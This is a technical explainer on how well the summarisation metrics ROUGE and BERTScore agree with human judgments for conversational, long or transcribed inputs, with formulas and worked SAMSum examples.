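# How valid ROUGE and BERTScore are for long, unstructured or spoken inputs

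## What the metrics are for and how their validity is tested

ROUGE and BERTScore are automatic metrics for judging machine-written summaries. Each compares a machine's summary with one written by a person and gives a higher score the more alike they are. ROUGE (2004) counts the words and word sequences the texts share. BERTScore (2019) compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each word, or piece of a word, in its context. Their developers tested them on written text. Researchers now also use them on summaries of meetings, chats, medical consultations and podcasts, where the input may be an hour of conversation with frequent interruptions. It isn't obvious that a high score means the same thing for these summaries.

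The source is the text a system has to summarise, such as a meeting transcript. The reference is a human-written summary used as the standard of comparison, and the candidate is the summary under test. *DialSummEval* (Gao and Wan, 2022) gives an example from SAMSum, a collection of about 16,000 messenger-style chats with human summaries. Ola writes "Hey running late" and then "I should be free by 8", and Kurt answers "Sure no prob, call me". The reference is "Ola should be free by 8. Kurt wants her to call him." The candidate, from the language model BART, is "Ola will be late. She should be free by 8. Kurt will call her."

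The last sentence gets Kurt's request backwards, but the candidate still scores 0.69 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. That is above BART's average of 0.53 over the 100 chats that Gao and Wan sampled.

### Neither metric reads the transcript

In their usual form, ROUGE and BERTScore compare the candidate only with the reference, not with the source. Because the calculation doesn't use the chat, it can't show who was supposed to call whom. In the example, "Ola will be late" is true, but the reference leaves it out, so the words "will" and "late" count against the candidate. "Kurt will call her" is false, yet three of its four words match the reference.

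Two candidates with the same wording and the same reference therefore get the same score, whether the source was a three-line chat or a two-hour council meeting. A long, rambling or badly transcribed source can affect these metrics only indirectly, through its effects on the reference, the candidate and the human ratings against which researchers check the scores. The survey *Summarizing Speech* (2025) similarly concludes that ROUGE and related metrics often miss what is particular to summaries of speech because they use neither the audio nor the transcript.

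One exception is *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated 14 metrics, including ROUGE, without human references. That leaves the source document as the text to compare with, so the results don't transfer directly to the usual test, which uses human references.

### Why researchers want automatic scores, and how much they use them

Human rating is slow. Lin, who introduced the metric in *ROUGE* (2004), estimated that even simple manual evaluation would take over 3,000 hours at the scale of the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of summarisation evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. In Gao and Wan's much smaller study, three students each rated 1,400 summaries of short chats on four qualities, which took about ten days. An earlier attempt on a crowdsourcing platform had taken one day, but the researchers set those ratings aside because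 the averages were nearly the same for every system, good or bad.

Human evaluation is especially slow when the input is long speech. According to *Summarizing Speech*, people who rate meeting summaries may have to watch a long video and read the full transcript before they can judge each summary on several criteria. By contrast, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, scored about 190 sentence pairs per second on a single graphics card.

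By 2010, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), researchers expected summarisation papers to use ROUGE, and human evaluation had become unusual at the main computational linguistics conferences. Researchers working on dialogue summarisation adopted ROUGE too. *CADS* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 133 papers on the subject from 2019 to March 2024 and found ROUGE in 127 of them and BERTScore in 38. For summarisation of all kinds of text, *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of recent papers at three conferences and BERTScore in 44%.

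*Summarizing Speech* reports that the share of BERTScore and a related metric grew from 2020 to 2023 and then began to fall. LLM judges (large language models prompted to rate a summary) appeared in 2023 and by 2025 were the second most used method, while ROUGE was still the most used.

People also use the scores to compare different kinds of meetings. *NLP for Local Governance Meeting Records* (2026) gives ROUGE-1 scores of 62 to 70 out of 100 for systems on MeetingBank, a set of city council meetings, and 35 to 42 on the English part of ELITR, a set of mostly technical project meetings. BERTScore shows a similar drop, from 77–82 to 46–52. The review attributes this to more varied meetings and a looser fit between transcripts and summaries. The ELITR summaries may well be worse, but their references may also stray further from the words people used in the meeting, which would lower the score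 of even a good summary. Finding out which explanation is right requires asking people to judge the summaries, because the scores alone can't distinguish between them.

### What counts as agreement with people

Validity here means agreement with human ratings: a metric is valid for some kind of summary to the extent that it gives high scores where people do and low scores where people do. People can rate many things, however. Kirstein and colleagues list ten qualities that papers on dialogue summarisation discuss. Four come up again and again, and Gao and Wan had their students rate each on a scale from 1 to 5:

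- Relevance is how well the summary captures the key points of the source, and only those.
- Factual consistency is whether what the summary says is true to the source.
- Coherence is how well the sentences hang together as a whole.
- Fluency is how well-written and grammatical the individual sentences are.

(Terms vary. Kirstein and colleagues use "consistency" for uniform style and tense, and "factuality" for truth to the source.) A summary can do well on one quality and badly on another. The candidate about Ola and Kurt, for example, is fluent, but one of its sentences is wrong. A metric that agreed perfectly with fluency ratings could be useless for catching errors, so knowing that a metric "correlates with human judgment" is of little use unless we also know which quality people judged.

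The raters don't fully agree with each other either. Gao and Wan discarded a score whenever two raters agreed and the third did not. After that, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.76 for coherence but only 0.56 for relevance. The lower agreement on relevance is awkward because researchers usually take ROUGE to reflect relevance.

### Correlation, and the two levels at which to measure it

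Studies express agreement as a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relation and −1 is perfect disagreement. Three coefficients are common. Pearson's measures how closely the paired scores fall along a straight line. Spearman's does the same with the scores' ranks, so only their order counts. Kendall's is the share of summary pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, leaving ties aside.

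The choice of coefficient usually matters less than the choice of what to correlate. Suppose *J* summarisers have each summarised the same *N* sources. Write *s<sub>ij</sub>* for the summary of source *i* by summariser *j*, *m* for the metric's score, *h* for the human rating and *R* for whichever coefficient one prefers. System-level correlation first averages each summariser's scores over all sources and then correlates the averages:

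$$r_{\text{sys}} = R\left(\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(s_{i1}), \ldots, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(s_{iJ})\right], \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(s_{i1}), \ldots, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(s_{iJ})\right]\right)$$

Summary-level correlation does it the other way round. It correlates the scores within each source and then averages the correlations:

$$r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R\big(\left[m(s_{i1}), \ldots, m(s_{iJ})\right], \left[h(s_{i1}), \ldots, h(s_{iJ})\right]\big)$$

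The two can differ a great deal. In this table, with invented numbers, each cell gives the metric's score and then the human rating.

| Source | Summariser A | Summariser B | Summariser C | Pearson within the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 4 | 0.30 / 3 | 0.40 / 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.40 / 4 | 0.50 / 2 | 0.30 / 3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 / 3 | 0.40 / 4 | 0.30 / 2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.47 / 3.67 | 0.40 / 3.00 | 0.33 / 2.33 | 0.17 |

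The averages in the bottom row fall on a straight line, so the system-level correlation is 1. The summary-level correlation is 0.17. The metric misorders some summaries of every source, but these errors cancel out when scores are averaged across sources.

Whether system-level or summary-level correlation matters more depends on how the metric will be used. A team choosing between three summarisers can tolerate a metric's errors on individual summaries if it tests on enough sources, but a clinic that wants to catch the one bad consultation note cannot. Gao and Wan found that, across 18 types of metric, almost all agreed with people better at the system level than at the summary level. A published correlation is therefore hard to use if it doesn't state its level.

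### What the first validations tested

Lin tested ROUGE on DUC data from 2001 to 2003, all of it news. The figures below are Pearson correlations at the system level, with one reference per summary and no preprocessing of the words. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words that a summary shares with its reference, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

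| Task | Systems | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100-word summary, 2001 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article, 100-word summary, 2002 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, 10-word summary, 2003 | 14 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several articles, 100-word summary, 2001 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several articles, 100-word summary, 2002 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
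| Several articles, 100-word summary, 2003 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The 0.99 in the second row is about as high as a correlation can be. The rest of the table shows that, even within news, agreement depended on the task and on how the words were counted. Correlations fell when the source was a group of articles instead of one, and Lin called achieving high agreement on that task an open research problem. He suspected that small samples were the cause, since judges had rated only about 30 summaries per system in two of the three years, against 149 or 295 for single articles. Leaving out very common words such as "the" and "of" raised ROUGE-1's correlation in the 2001 multi-article task from 0.48 to 0.86.

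The human scores in this test were narrower than the four qualities above. The DUC judges went through one human-written summary unit by unit and marked how much of each unit's content the candidate covered, so they were comparing the candidate with a reference, as ROUGE does. A correlation of 0.99 with their scores means that counting shared words can stand in for a person who looks for shared content. It doesn't show whether the candidates were true to the articles or well written.

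Zhang and colleagues did not test BERTScore on summaries. Their main data came from a 2018 machine-translation evaluation with 149 systems and 14 language pairs. For translation into English, the system-level Pearson correlation of BERTScore's F1 version, which balances precision and recall, was between 0.988 and 0.999 for six of the seven languages. For Turkish, with only five systems, it was 0.499. Sentence-level Kendall correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.55. These are much lower than most of the system-level figures, though Kendall values tend to be lower than Pearson values. They are well above the 0.15 to 0.42 of BLEU, the standard translation metric of the time.

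Their second test used image captions from twelve systems. The human measure was the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption. BERTScore's recall version correlated with this measure at 0.89, the F1 version at 0.32 and the precision version at −0.11, while ROUGE-L correlated at 0.09. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation, but the caption results favour recall. The right variant seems to depend on the task, and nobody had yet checked which one suits summaries.

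These texts were all written and short. BERTScore's tests compared single sentences, and Lin's tests used summaries of news text that ranged from 10 to 400 words. None of the tests involved speakers taking turns, disfluencies (filled pauses, repetitions and self-corrections), or transcription errors from automatic speech recognition. In 2022, Gao and Wan remarked that the developers of such metrics had still hardly tested them on dialogue summaries.

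The early figures also don't describe today's summarisers. *References Matter* reports new ratings of summaries written by four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, for 48 documents in 12 genres, and finds weak or no correlation between the metrics and the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues found weak or negative correlations for ROUGE on documents ranging from short news articles to legal and government texts of up to 27,000 words, though without human-written references. The correlations are probably weak partly because the summaries have become hard to tell apart. In *References Matter*, the four models' average relevance ratings all lay between 4.07 and 4.26 out of 5, which leaves very little difference for a metric to detect.

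## How ROUGE counts overlap, and what conversation does to the count

ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest shared sequence. ROUGE-SU4 counts single words plus pairs with a small gap between them. Each score can be reported as recall, the share of the reference's units that the candidate also contains; precision, the share of the candidate's units that the reference also contains; or F1, which balances the two.

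Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall, and the DUC evaluations weighted ROUGE-L so heavily towards recall that precision did not count. That was fair as long as every system wrote summaries of the same length, but neural summarisers usually don't. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) traces the switch to F1 to a 2016 paper, which argued that recall favours longer summaries and that F1 can penalise them. Later work on neural summarisers adopted F1 without further discussion.

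### The formulas

Call the candidate *c* and the reference *r*, and write |*c*| and |*r*| for their lengths in words. An n-gram is a run of *N* consecutive words, and *T<sub>N</sub>*(*x*) is the number of n-grams in text *x*, which is its length minus *N* plus 1. ROUGE-N first counts the matches:

$$M_N = \sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_c(g),\ \text{count}_r(g)\big)$$

The sum runs over all distinct n-grams *g*. Because it takes the smaller of the two counts, a candidate gains nothing by repeating a word more often than the reference does. Then

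$$P = \frac{M_N}{T_N(c)}, \qquad R = \frac{M_N}{T_N(r)}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2M_N}{T_N(c)+T_N(r)}$$

ROUGE-L replaces the n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), whose words may have others in between:

$$P_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(c,r)}{|c|}, \qquad R_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(c,r)}{|r|}$$

In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one pair of adjacent words with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

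When a summary has several sentences, Lin's method compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence separately, marks the words of the reference sentence that belong to any of these subsequences, and counts the marked words:

$$P_L = \frac{\sum_i \text{LCS}_\cup(r_i,c)}{|c|}, \qquad R_L = \frac{\sum_i \text{LCS}_\cup(r_i,c)}{|r|}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th reference sentence and the subscript ∪ stands for this pooling of matches.

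ROUGE-SU4 counts pairs of words that stand in the same order in both texts with at most four other words between them. It adds the single words, since otherwise a sentence with all the right words in reverse order would score zero. If *S*<sub>4</sub>(*c*,*r*) is the number of matching pairs and *D*<sub>4</sub>(*x*) the number of such pairs in text *x*, then

$$P_{SU4} = \frac{S_4(c,r)+M_1}{D_4(c)+|c|}, \qquad R_{SU4} = \frac{S_4(c,r)+M_1}{D_4(r)+|r|}$$

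For ROUGE-L and ROUGE-SU4, F1 again combines precision and recall as 2*PR*/(*P*+*R*).

With several references, Lin scores the candidate against each one and keeps the highest score. His software also applies jackknifing, which leaves out each reference in turn, takes the highest score among the rest and averages the results. If a candidate scores 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 against three references, the plain maximum is 0.50 and the jackknifed score is 0.47, the average of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40. Jackknifing makes human and machine scores comparable, because a human summary can only be compared with the references that other people wrote. Some researchers use the plain mean, here 0.40. *References Matter* found that the mean ranks summarisers more stably than the maximum. On one set of news articles, the maximum needed five to ten references to produce rankings about as stable as BERTScore's with one.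 SAMSum, like most summarisation datasets, has only one reference per source.

### A false summary that outscores a true one

*SAMSum Corpus* (Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues, 2019) includes a chat in which Randolph asks Maya whether she is still in the pharmacy and would buy him some earplugs. She asks how many pairs, he says four or five packs, and she promises five. The 12-word reference summary is "maya will buy 5 packs of earplugs for randolph at the pharmacy". Two neural summarisers of the time produced the candidates in this table. The first is false because it swaps the buyer and recipient. The second is true but doesn't mention earplugs.

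| | "randolph will buy some earplugs for maya" (7 words) | "maya is in the pharmacy . maya will get 5" (9 words) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 matches | randolph, will, buy, earplugs, for, maya | maya, the, pharmacy, will, 5 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 2 × 6 / (7 + 12) = 0.63 | 2 × 5 / (9 + 12) = 0.48 |
| ROUGE-2 matches | will buy, earplugs for | the pharmacy, maya will |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 2 × 2 / (6 + 11) = 0.24 | 2 × 2 / (8 + 11) = 0.21 |
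| ROUGE-L matches | will, buy, earplugs, for | maya, will, 5, the, pharmacy |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 2 × 4 / (7 + 12) = 0.42 | 2 × 5 / (9 + 12) = 0.48 |

Gliwa and colleagues report these scores. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are higher for the false summary. ROUGE-L is higher for the true one, but only if the software splits the candidate into sentences and pools their matches. The first sentence of the true candidate shares "maya … the pharmacy" with the reference, and the second shares "maya will … 5". Together they cover five different words of the reference, since "maya" counts once. If the software treats the candidate as one long sentence, it can't combine these matches, because the reference puts "will" and "5" before "the pharmacy" and the candidate puts them after. The longest common sequence is then three words, and the score falls to 2 × 3 / (9 + 12) = 0.29, below the 0.42 of the false summary.

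ROUGE-SU4, which Gliwa and colleagues don't report, also scores the false summary higher, at 0.26 against 0.22 if word pairs are counted only within sentences. But a third summary of this chat scored higher than both on all three reported versions of ROUGE, at 64/38/64. It says that Randolph is in the pharmacy and buys earplugs for himself, then adds that Maya will get 5. It is longer than the others, so it contains more of the reference's words.

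One chat proves little about how often this happens, but it lets us trace, word by word, how conversation affects the count. Gliwa and colleagues also collected human ratings, and ROUGE scores matched those ratings less closely for chats than for news.

### Who did what to whom

Nearly every fact in a chat or a meeting belongs to a speaker, more so than in a news article, and speakers constantly ask each other for things, make promises and refuse requests. A summariser can confuse two speakers and still get every other word right. Suppose a candidate copied the pharmacy reference exactly, except that it swapped the two names. Its ROUGE-1 would be 100, its ROUGE-2 would be 73 because 8 of the 11 adjacent word pairs survive, and its ROUGE-L would be 83.

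The penalty for swapping two names is very small in longer summaries. The swap changes at most four adjacent word pairs, so in a 200-word meeting summary it lowers ROUGE-2 by about 2 points and leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged, even though it may assign a task to the wrong person.

Liu and Liu (2008), in *Correlation between ROUGE and Human Evaluation of Extractive Meeting Summaries*, attached the speaker's identity to every word before running ROUGE, so that "yes" from one participant no longer matched "yes" from another. This remedy works only for extractive summaries, which consist of utterances copied from the transcript, because the words in an abstractive summary are newly written and have no speaker.

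### "I" in the chat, "Maya" in the summary

People in conversation say "I" and "you", while the guidelines for SAMSum's references asked for the third person and for names. Maya's line "i'll get you 5" gives the outcome of the chat, but it shares only "5" with the reference, or two words if her name label counts. This mismatch lowers the scores of extractive summaries most. Gliwa and colleagues' best simple baseline copied the three longest utterances of each chat, and it scored 36/8/36 on the pharmacy chat.

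Bertsch, Neubig and Gormley (2022) give an idea of the size of the effect in *He Said, She Said*. They trained a model to rewrite chats line by line in the third person, so that "I need a new printer :/" from Laura becomes "Laura is frustrated that she needs a new printer." They then had a program that could see the reference pick the lines that gave the highest ROUGE, which shows the ceiling for any method that selects lines. Rewriting the SAMSum chats raised this ceiling from 45.9 to 50.6 for ROUGE-1, from 16.4 to 21.4 for ROUGE-2 and from 34.8 to 39.1 for ROUGE-L.

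So rewording added four to five points even when the best possible lines were selected. Part of that gain is fair, because the rewriting also works out whom "you" refers to and puts emoticons into words, and a reader who sees only three lines of a chat would want both. ROUGE doesn't separate this gain in clarity from changes that often don't matter, such as replacing "I" with "Laura".

Poor rewritings of conversation can also score well on ROUGE-1. Bertsch and colleagues tested a crude rule that puts "says" after the speaker's name and replaces each "I" with that name. One result was "Igor says Shit, Igor has got so much to do at work". The rule's output was clearly lacking on manual inspection, but it scored 61.8 on ROUGE-1 against human rewritings, close to the 63.6 of a trained model. The gap was wider on ROUGE-2, where the rule scored 35.9 and the model 40.7.

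### One agreement, many correct wordings

A news article tends to state its main fact in a sentence that both the reference and the candidate can borrow, but in conversation the fact may emerge only over several turns. In another SAMSum chat, Paul asks Cindy what colour of flowers to get. She says anything but yellow, rejects his suggestion of pink, says maybe red, and finally tells him to get red roses. A fair summary could report the question, the discussion or the outcome. The reference summary gives the outcome, "paul will buy red roses following cindy's advice". A candidate saying that Paul asked Cindy what colour to buy scored 35/0/24, while one claiming that neither of them likes red roses scored 47/13/35. Gliwa and colleagues count the first as correct and the second as wrong.

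Correct summaries of the same text can differ widely in wording, even when the text is not a conversation. *References Matter* scored human summaries of the same document against each other and found average ROUGE-L scores of only 25 to 29 out of 100 on three datasets. On the dataset with eleven human summaries per news article, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points on average, while the outputs of all the tested models differed by less than 20. The choice of reference can therefore affect a model's score more than the quality of its summaries does.

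Two of those three datasets are news, so the figures don't show that conversation widens the spread, though it probably does. *Summarizing Speech* notes that podcast summaries tend to be longer and less tied to the original wording than news summaries. It also cites evidence that people who listen to a recording write more selective and more accurate summaries than people who read the transcript, so two careful annotators may produce references with different content for the same recording.

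### "Uh", "I mean" and other accidental matches

An extractive summary copies the speakers' disfluencies, such as "you know", along with the content. If the reference is extractive too, as in Liu and Liu's study, these words can match even when the content differs. For example, the invented reference utterance "uh i mean we need the cheaper chip" and the candidate "uh i mean the case is too big" are about different things but share four of their eight words. ROUGE-1 is therefore 0.50, and ROUGE-2 is 0.29 because "uh i" and "i mean" match. Without the disfluencies, the only match is "the", so ROUGE-1 drops to 0.20 and ROUGE-2 to zero.

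Disfluencies can raise the score of a bad selection, but when the reference is clean they can also lower the score of a good one. A candidate that picks exactly the right utterance but keeps "uh i mean" scores 0.77 on ROUGE-1 instead of 1, because three of its eight words match nothing. Liu and Liu marked disfluencies by hand in six research meetings and ran ROUGE with and without them. Removing them improved ROUGE's agreement with human judgments on some qualities and worsened it on others.

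This problem has shrunk since 2008. Abstractive summaries are now the most common kind for speech, according to *Summarizing Speech*, and a model that generates its own sentences is unlikely to include fillers such as "uh".

### Misheard names

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) adds errors of its own, and a summariser that reads the transcript may copy them. *Minuteman* (2023), which describes a tool that helps people take meeting minutes with a language model, found that most transcription errors in its test meetings fell on names. For instance, a server program called Kea became "care". The test was hard because the meetings had non-native speakers and poor microphones, and the tool used a small version of the speech recogniser Whisper.

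Newer recognisers still have some of this weakness. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (November 2026), a comparison of dictation systems, found that every system wrote English names correctly less often than other words. Only the largest gap, 9.7 percentage points, remained clear after correction for the number of comparisons. Much of the difference came from messages that people whispered or dictated next to a running fan. In quiet recordings, no system had a clear gap. Meetings are seldom that quiet, but they also differ from dictation by one person.

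Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words in that test, so even the largest gap added just 0.2 points to the overall error rate. Names affect the score of a short summary far more. If a recogniser transcribed "Maya" as "Maia" throughout the pharmacy conversation, the true candidate would lose one of its five matching words, and its ROUGE-1 would drop from 48 to 38 and its ROUGE-2 from 21 to 11. The scores would drop by the same amount if the transcript turned Maya into Maria, and Maria were another person in the meeting, although a reader would mind that error very much and would hardly mind "Maia".

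Typing errors in chats have the same effect. One summariser copied the typo "hte" from a chat whose reference summary was "ashleigh got the job". The typo lowered its ROUGE-1 by 25 points and its ROUGE-2 by two thirds.

*Attention-based Multi-hypothesis Fusion for Speech Summarization* (2021) reports that summaries of instructional videos and TED talks have much lower ROUGE scores when they are made from ASR output than from correct transcripts. Some of that gap must come from statements that are wrong because the transcript was garbled, and some from correct statements that contain misspelled words. The score doesn't show how much comes from each.

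### What length does

ROUGE has no context window, so it can score text of any length without truncating it. It uses the same formulas for a 2,000-word set of minutes as for a one-line chat summary, but length still affects the score.

Part of the effect is chance. If the words of two unrelated summaries were drawn at random from ordinary text, a word that makes up 1% of that text would have just under a one in a hundred chance of appearing in both summaries when each is ten words long. When each is a thousand words long, the word appears about ten times in each, and around eight of those occurrences match. Added up over all the common words, these matches give two long texts on different subjects a sizeable overlap.

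Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, measured this kind of overlap. They paired summaries by three models, BART, Longformer and T5, with references for other texts, and estimated how the score changed with candidate length, holding source and reference length constant. For each step of ten percentiles in candidate length, ROUGE-1 rose by 0.46 points on news, 0.86 on how-to articles and 0.30 on Reddit posts. On news, that adds up to roughly 4 points between the shortest and longest tenths of candidates, even though every summary was of the wrong article. ROUGE-2 rose by only 0.03 per step on news and 0.02 on Reddit, as expected, because unrelated texts share far fewer word pairs than single words. On how-to articles, however, it rose by 0.44.

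F1 doesn't remove the effect. Each word added to the candidate adds 1 to the denominator of 2*M*/(|*c*| + |*r*|), and adds 2 to the numerator if it matches. On average, an added word therefore raises the score if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.30, that means any chance above 15%. When the candidate is short, most of the reference's words are still unmatched, so almost any sentence on the subject raises the score. As the candidate grows, fewer unmatched words remain, and eventually additions lower the score.

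Sun and colleagues found this curve on news from CNN and the Daily Mail. ROUGE F1 rose steeply with summary length up to about 100 words, then slowly declined. The 16 systems they compared all averaged between 43 and 85 words per summary, where the curve is still rising. Across that range, a program that picked sentences at random gained 5 ROUGE-1 points just by picking more of them. Headlines have a similar curve at shorter lengths. According to *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020), a baseline that copies the opening words of a sentence scores 4.2 points higher with 18 words than with the usual 8.

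To correct for length, Sun and colleagues proposed dividing a system's F1 by that of a random summarizer at the same length. This can reverse a ranking. Copying the first three sentences of the article, 85 words on average, had an F1 of 0.401, while a system that selected and shortened sentences to 43 words had 0.362. Dividing by the random scores of 0.296 and 0.245 gives 1.35 for copying and 1.47 for the other system, which ranks the shorter summaries higher.

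It is less clear whether longer summaries should score higher. Sun and colleagues admit that a system with short summaries can more easily beat a short random one by a wide margin. People also like longer summaries, up to a point. In a small test, raters gave the first 50 words of an article 4.13 out of 7 for informativeness and the first 110 words 5.22, so some of the rise in ROUGE with length reflects content that readers value. A formula can't determine how much brevity is worth, and *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) recommends judging length as a separate quality. It found two news summarisers with nearly the same ROUGE-1 F1 although one wrote about 40% more than the other, so equal scores can hide a difference in length that any reader would notice.

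Another option is to keep the length fixed. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) used only references of 95 to 105 words and asked its language models for 100 words. This is practical in an experiment but harder for meetings, because a two-hour discussion needs a longer summary than a ten-minute one.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of summaries of several news articles at once, found that ROUGE-L fell steadily as the input grew from under 1,200 words to over 2,500. The paper attributes the fall at least partly to the metric, because a summariser that has to leave out more has more chances to choose differently from the person who wrote the reference. The length of the reference also affects how well ROUGE agrees with human judgments. *SMART* (2022), which introduces a rival metric that matches whole sentences, found that other metrics' advantage over ROUGE generally grew as references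 got longer than 43 tokens (words or parts of words). ROUGE also did comparatively badly on the shortest references.

A ROUGE-1 of 40 therefore means something different for a page of minutes than for a one-sentence chat summary. The page gets more matches by chance, which raises its score, but writing it involves many more decisions about what to include, which makes a high score harder to reach. Which effect is stronger will vary with the dataset.

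### The software matters too

All of this assumes that the program computes ROUGE correctly. *Summarizing Speech*, citing Grusky (2023), notes that errors in ROUGE implementations have led to incorrect evaluations.

Even correct programs can give different scores, because they offer choices that papers don't always report. The summary in the pharmacy example scores 48 or 29 depending on whether ROUGE-L takes sentence boundaries into account, a far larger difference than the gap between most competing systems. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, the documentation for one Python implementation, lists the two calculations as separate scores, "rougeL" and "rougeLsum". Both are 0.5 in its printed example, and they always agree when each text is a single sentence. A quick trial on one sentence therefore can't show which of them a program computes, though the choice can matter a great deal for minutes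 of twenty sentences.

Programs and papers also differ in whether they reduce words to their stems, so that "buys" matches "buy", and in how they handle several references. TorchMetrics uses the best match by default. Gliwa and colleagues state that they used F1 with stemming and name their software, py-rouge, so readers can recompute their figures by hand. Comparing a new system with a published ROUGE-L score requires the same details. If the paper omits them, it is safer to rescore both systems' summaries with one program.

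## How BERTScore matches embeddings, and what conversation does to the match

ROUGE gives no credit when the reference has "buys" and the candidate has "purchases". BERTScore gives partial credit for such a pair because it compares embeddings instead of spellings.

### From two texts to one score

The calculation has five steps.

1. Split both texts into tokens. Common words stay whole, while rare ones, including many surnames and product names, break into pieces.
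2. Run each text separately through a language model, usually BERT or its successor RoBERTa. The model gives every token an embedding that depends on the words around it, so "call" in "a phone call" and "call" in "call a vote" get different numbers. The usual models read at most 510 tokens of each text, so a longer summary loses its end here.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every reference token with every candidate token. It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
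4. Let each token take its best match in the other text.
5. Average the best matches. The average over the reference's tokens is recall, the average over the candidate's tokens is precision, and F1 combines them as in ROUGE.

Write **r**<sub>i</sub> and **c**<sub>j</sub> for the embeddings of the reference and candidate tokens, scaled to length 1, and |*r*| and |*c*| for the numbers of tokens. Then

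$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{c}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\ \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{c}_j$$

Suppose the reference is "Maya buys earplugs" and the candidate is "Maya will purchase earplugs". The similarities in this table are invented.

| | Maya | will | purchase | earplugs | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maya** | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
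| **buys** | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| **earplugs** | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Best in column | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.90 | |

Recall is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.90. Precision is (0.95 + 0.55 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.81, and F1 is 0.85. For the same pair, ROUGE-1 is 0.57 and ROUGE-2 is zero.

The reference's "buys" is the best match for both "will" and "purchase". One token can be the best match for several others, so a candidate that makes the same point three times can match all three versions to a single phrase in the reference. Zhang and colleagues compared this greedy method with a stricter one that makes tokens share out their matches. In the simplest setting, greedy matching agreed slightly better with human ratings for six of seven languages translated into English, and the stricter method brought no consistent gain. The tests used single sentences, though,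 which have less room for repetition than a page of minutes.

### Rare words, baselines and the choice of model

An optional weighting makes rare tokens count for more. With *M* references in the test set, the weight of a token *w* is

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{M}\right)$$

If 90 of 100 references contain "the" and only one contains "earplugs", "the" gets a weight of about 0.11 and "earplugs" about 4.6. Recall and precision then become weighted averages. On image captions, the weighting raised recall's correlation with human judgments from 0.89 to 0.92. On translations, it sometimes helped a little and sometimes didn't help at all, and Zhang and colleagues ran most of their later tests without it.

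For conversation, the weighting could make errors in names matter more or less, depending on the collection. In a collection of unrelated chats, a speaker's name appears in few references, so a wrong name would lower the score more. In the minutes of one committee, the chair's name appears in nearly every reference and would get almost no weight. The word "not" is common everywhere, so the weighting makes negation matter even less.

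Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but raw BERTScores bunch near the top. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this comes from the geometry the models learn, in which even unrelated tokens have fairly similar embeddings. Taking the best match for each token pushes the average up further. To make the numbers easier to read, they paired random sentences from the web a million times, took the average score *b* as a baseline, and rescaled:

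$$\hat{F} = \frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

The same formula works for recall and precision. One German-to-English translation system had a raw F1 of 0.943 and a rescaled F1 of 0.664, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Two unrelated English sentences therefore score about 0.83 on the raw scale, and a raw score of 0.90, which looks excellent, becomes 0.41 after rescaling. Rescaling doesn't change which summary ranks higher. However, the baseline comes from single sentences. A token in a long summary has hundreds of possible matches instead of about twenty, so two unrelated long summaries probably score above 0.83.

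The baseline also depends on the model. An English-to-German system had a raw F1 of only 0.867, but its rescaled score was 0.656, almost the same as that of the system above. The raw scores differed largely because Zhang and colleagues used RoBERTa for English and a multilingual BERT for German.

Each model also produces a set of embeddings at every layer, and BERTScore uses just one set. Zhang and colleagues picked the layer that agreed best with human ratings of translations: the 17th of 24 for RoBERTa-large, the 9th of 12 for BERT-base and the 5th of 12 for XLNet-base. Agreement dropped markedly in the final layers. Because they tuned this choice on translations, another layer might suit summaries better.

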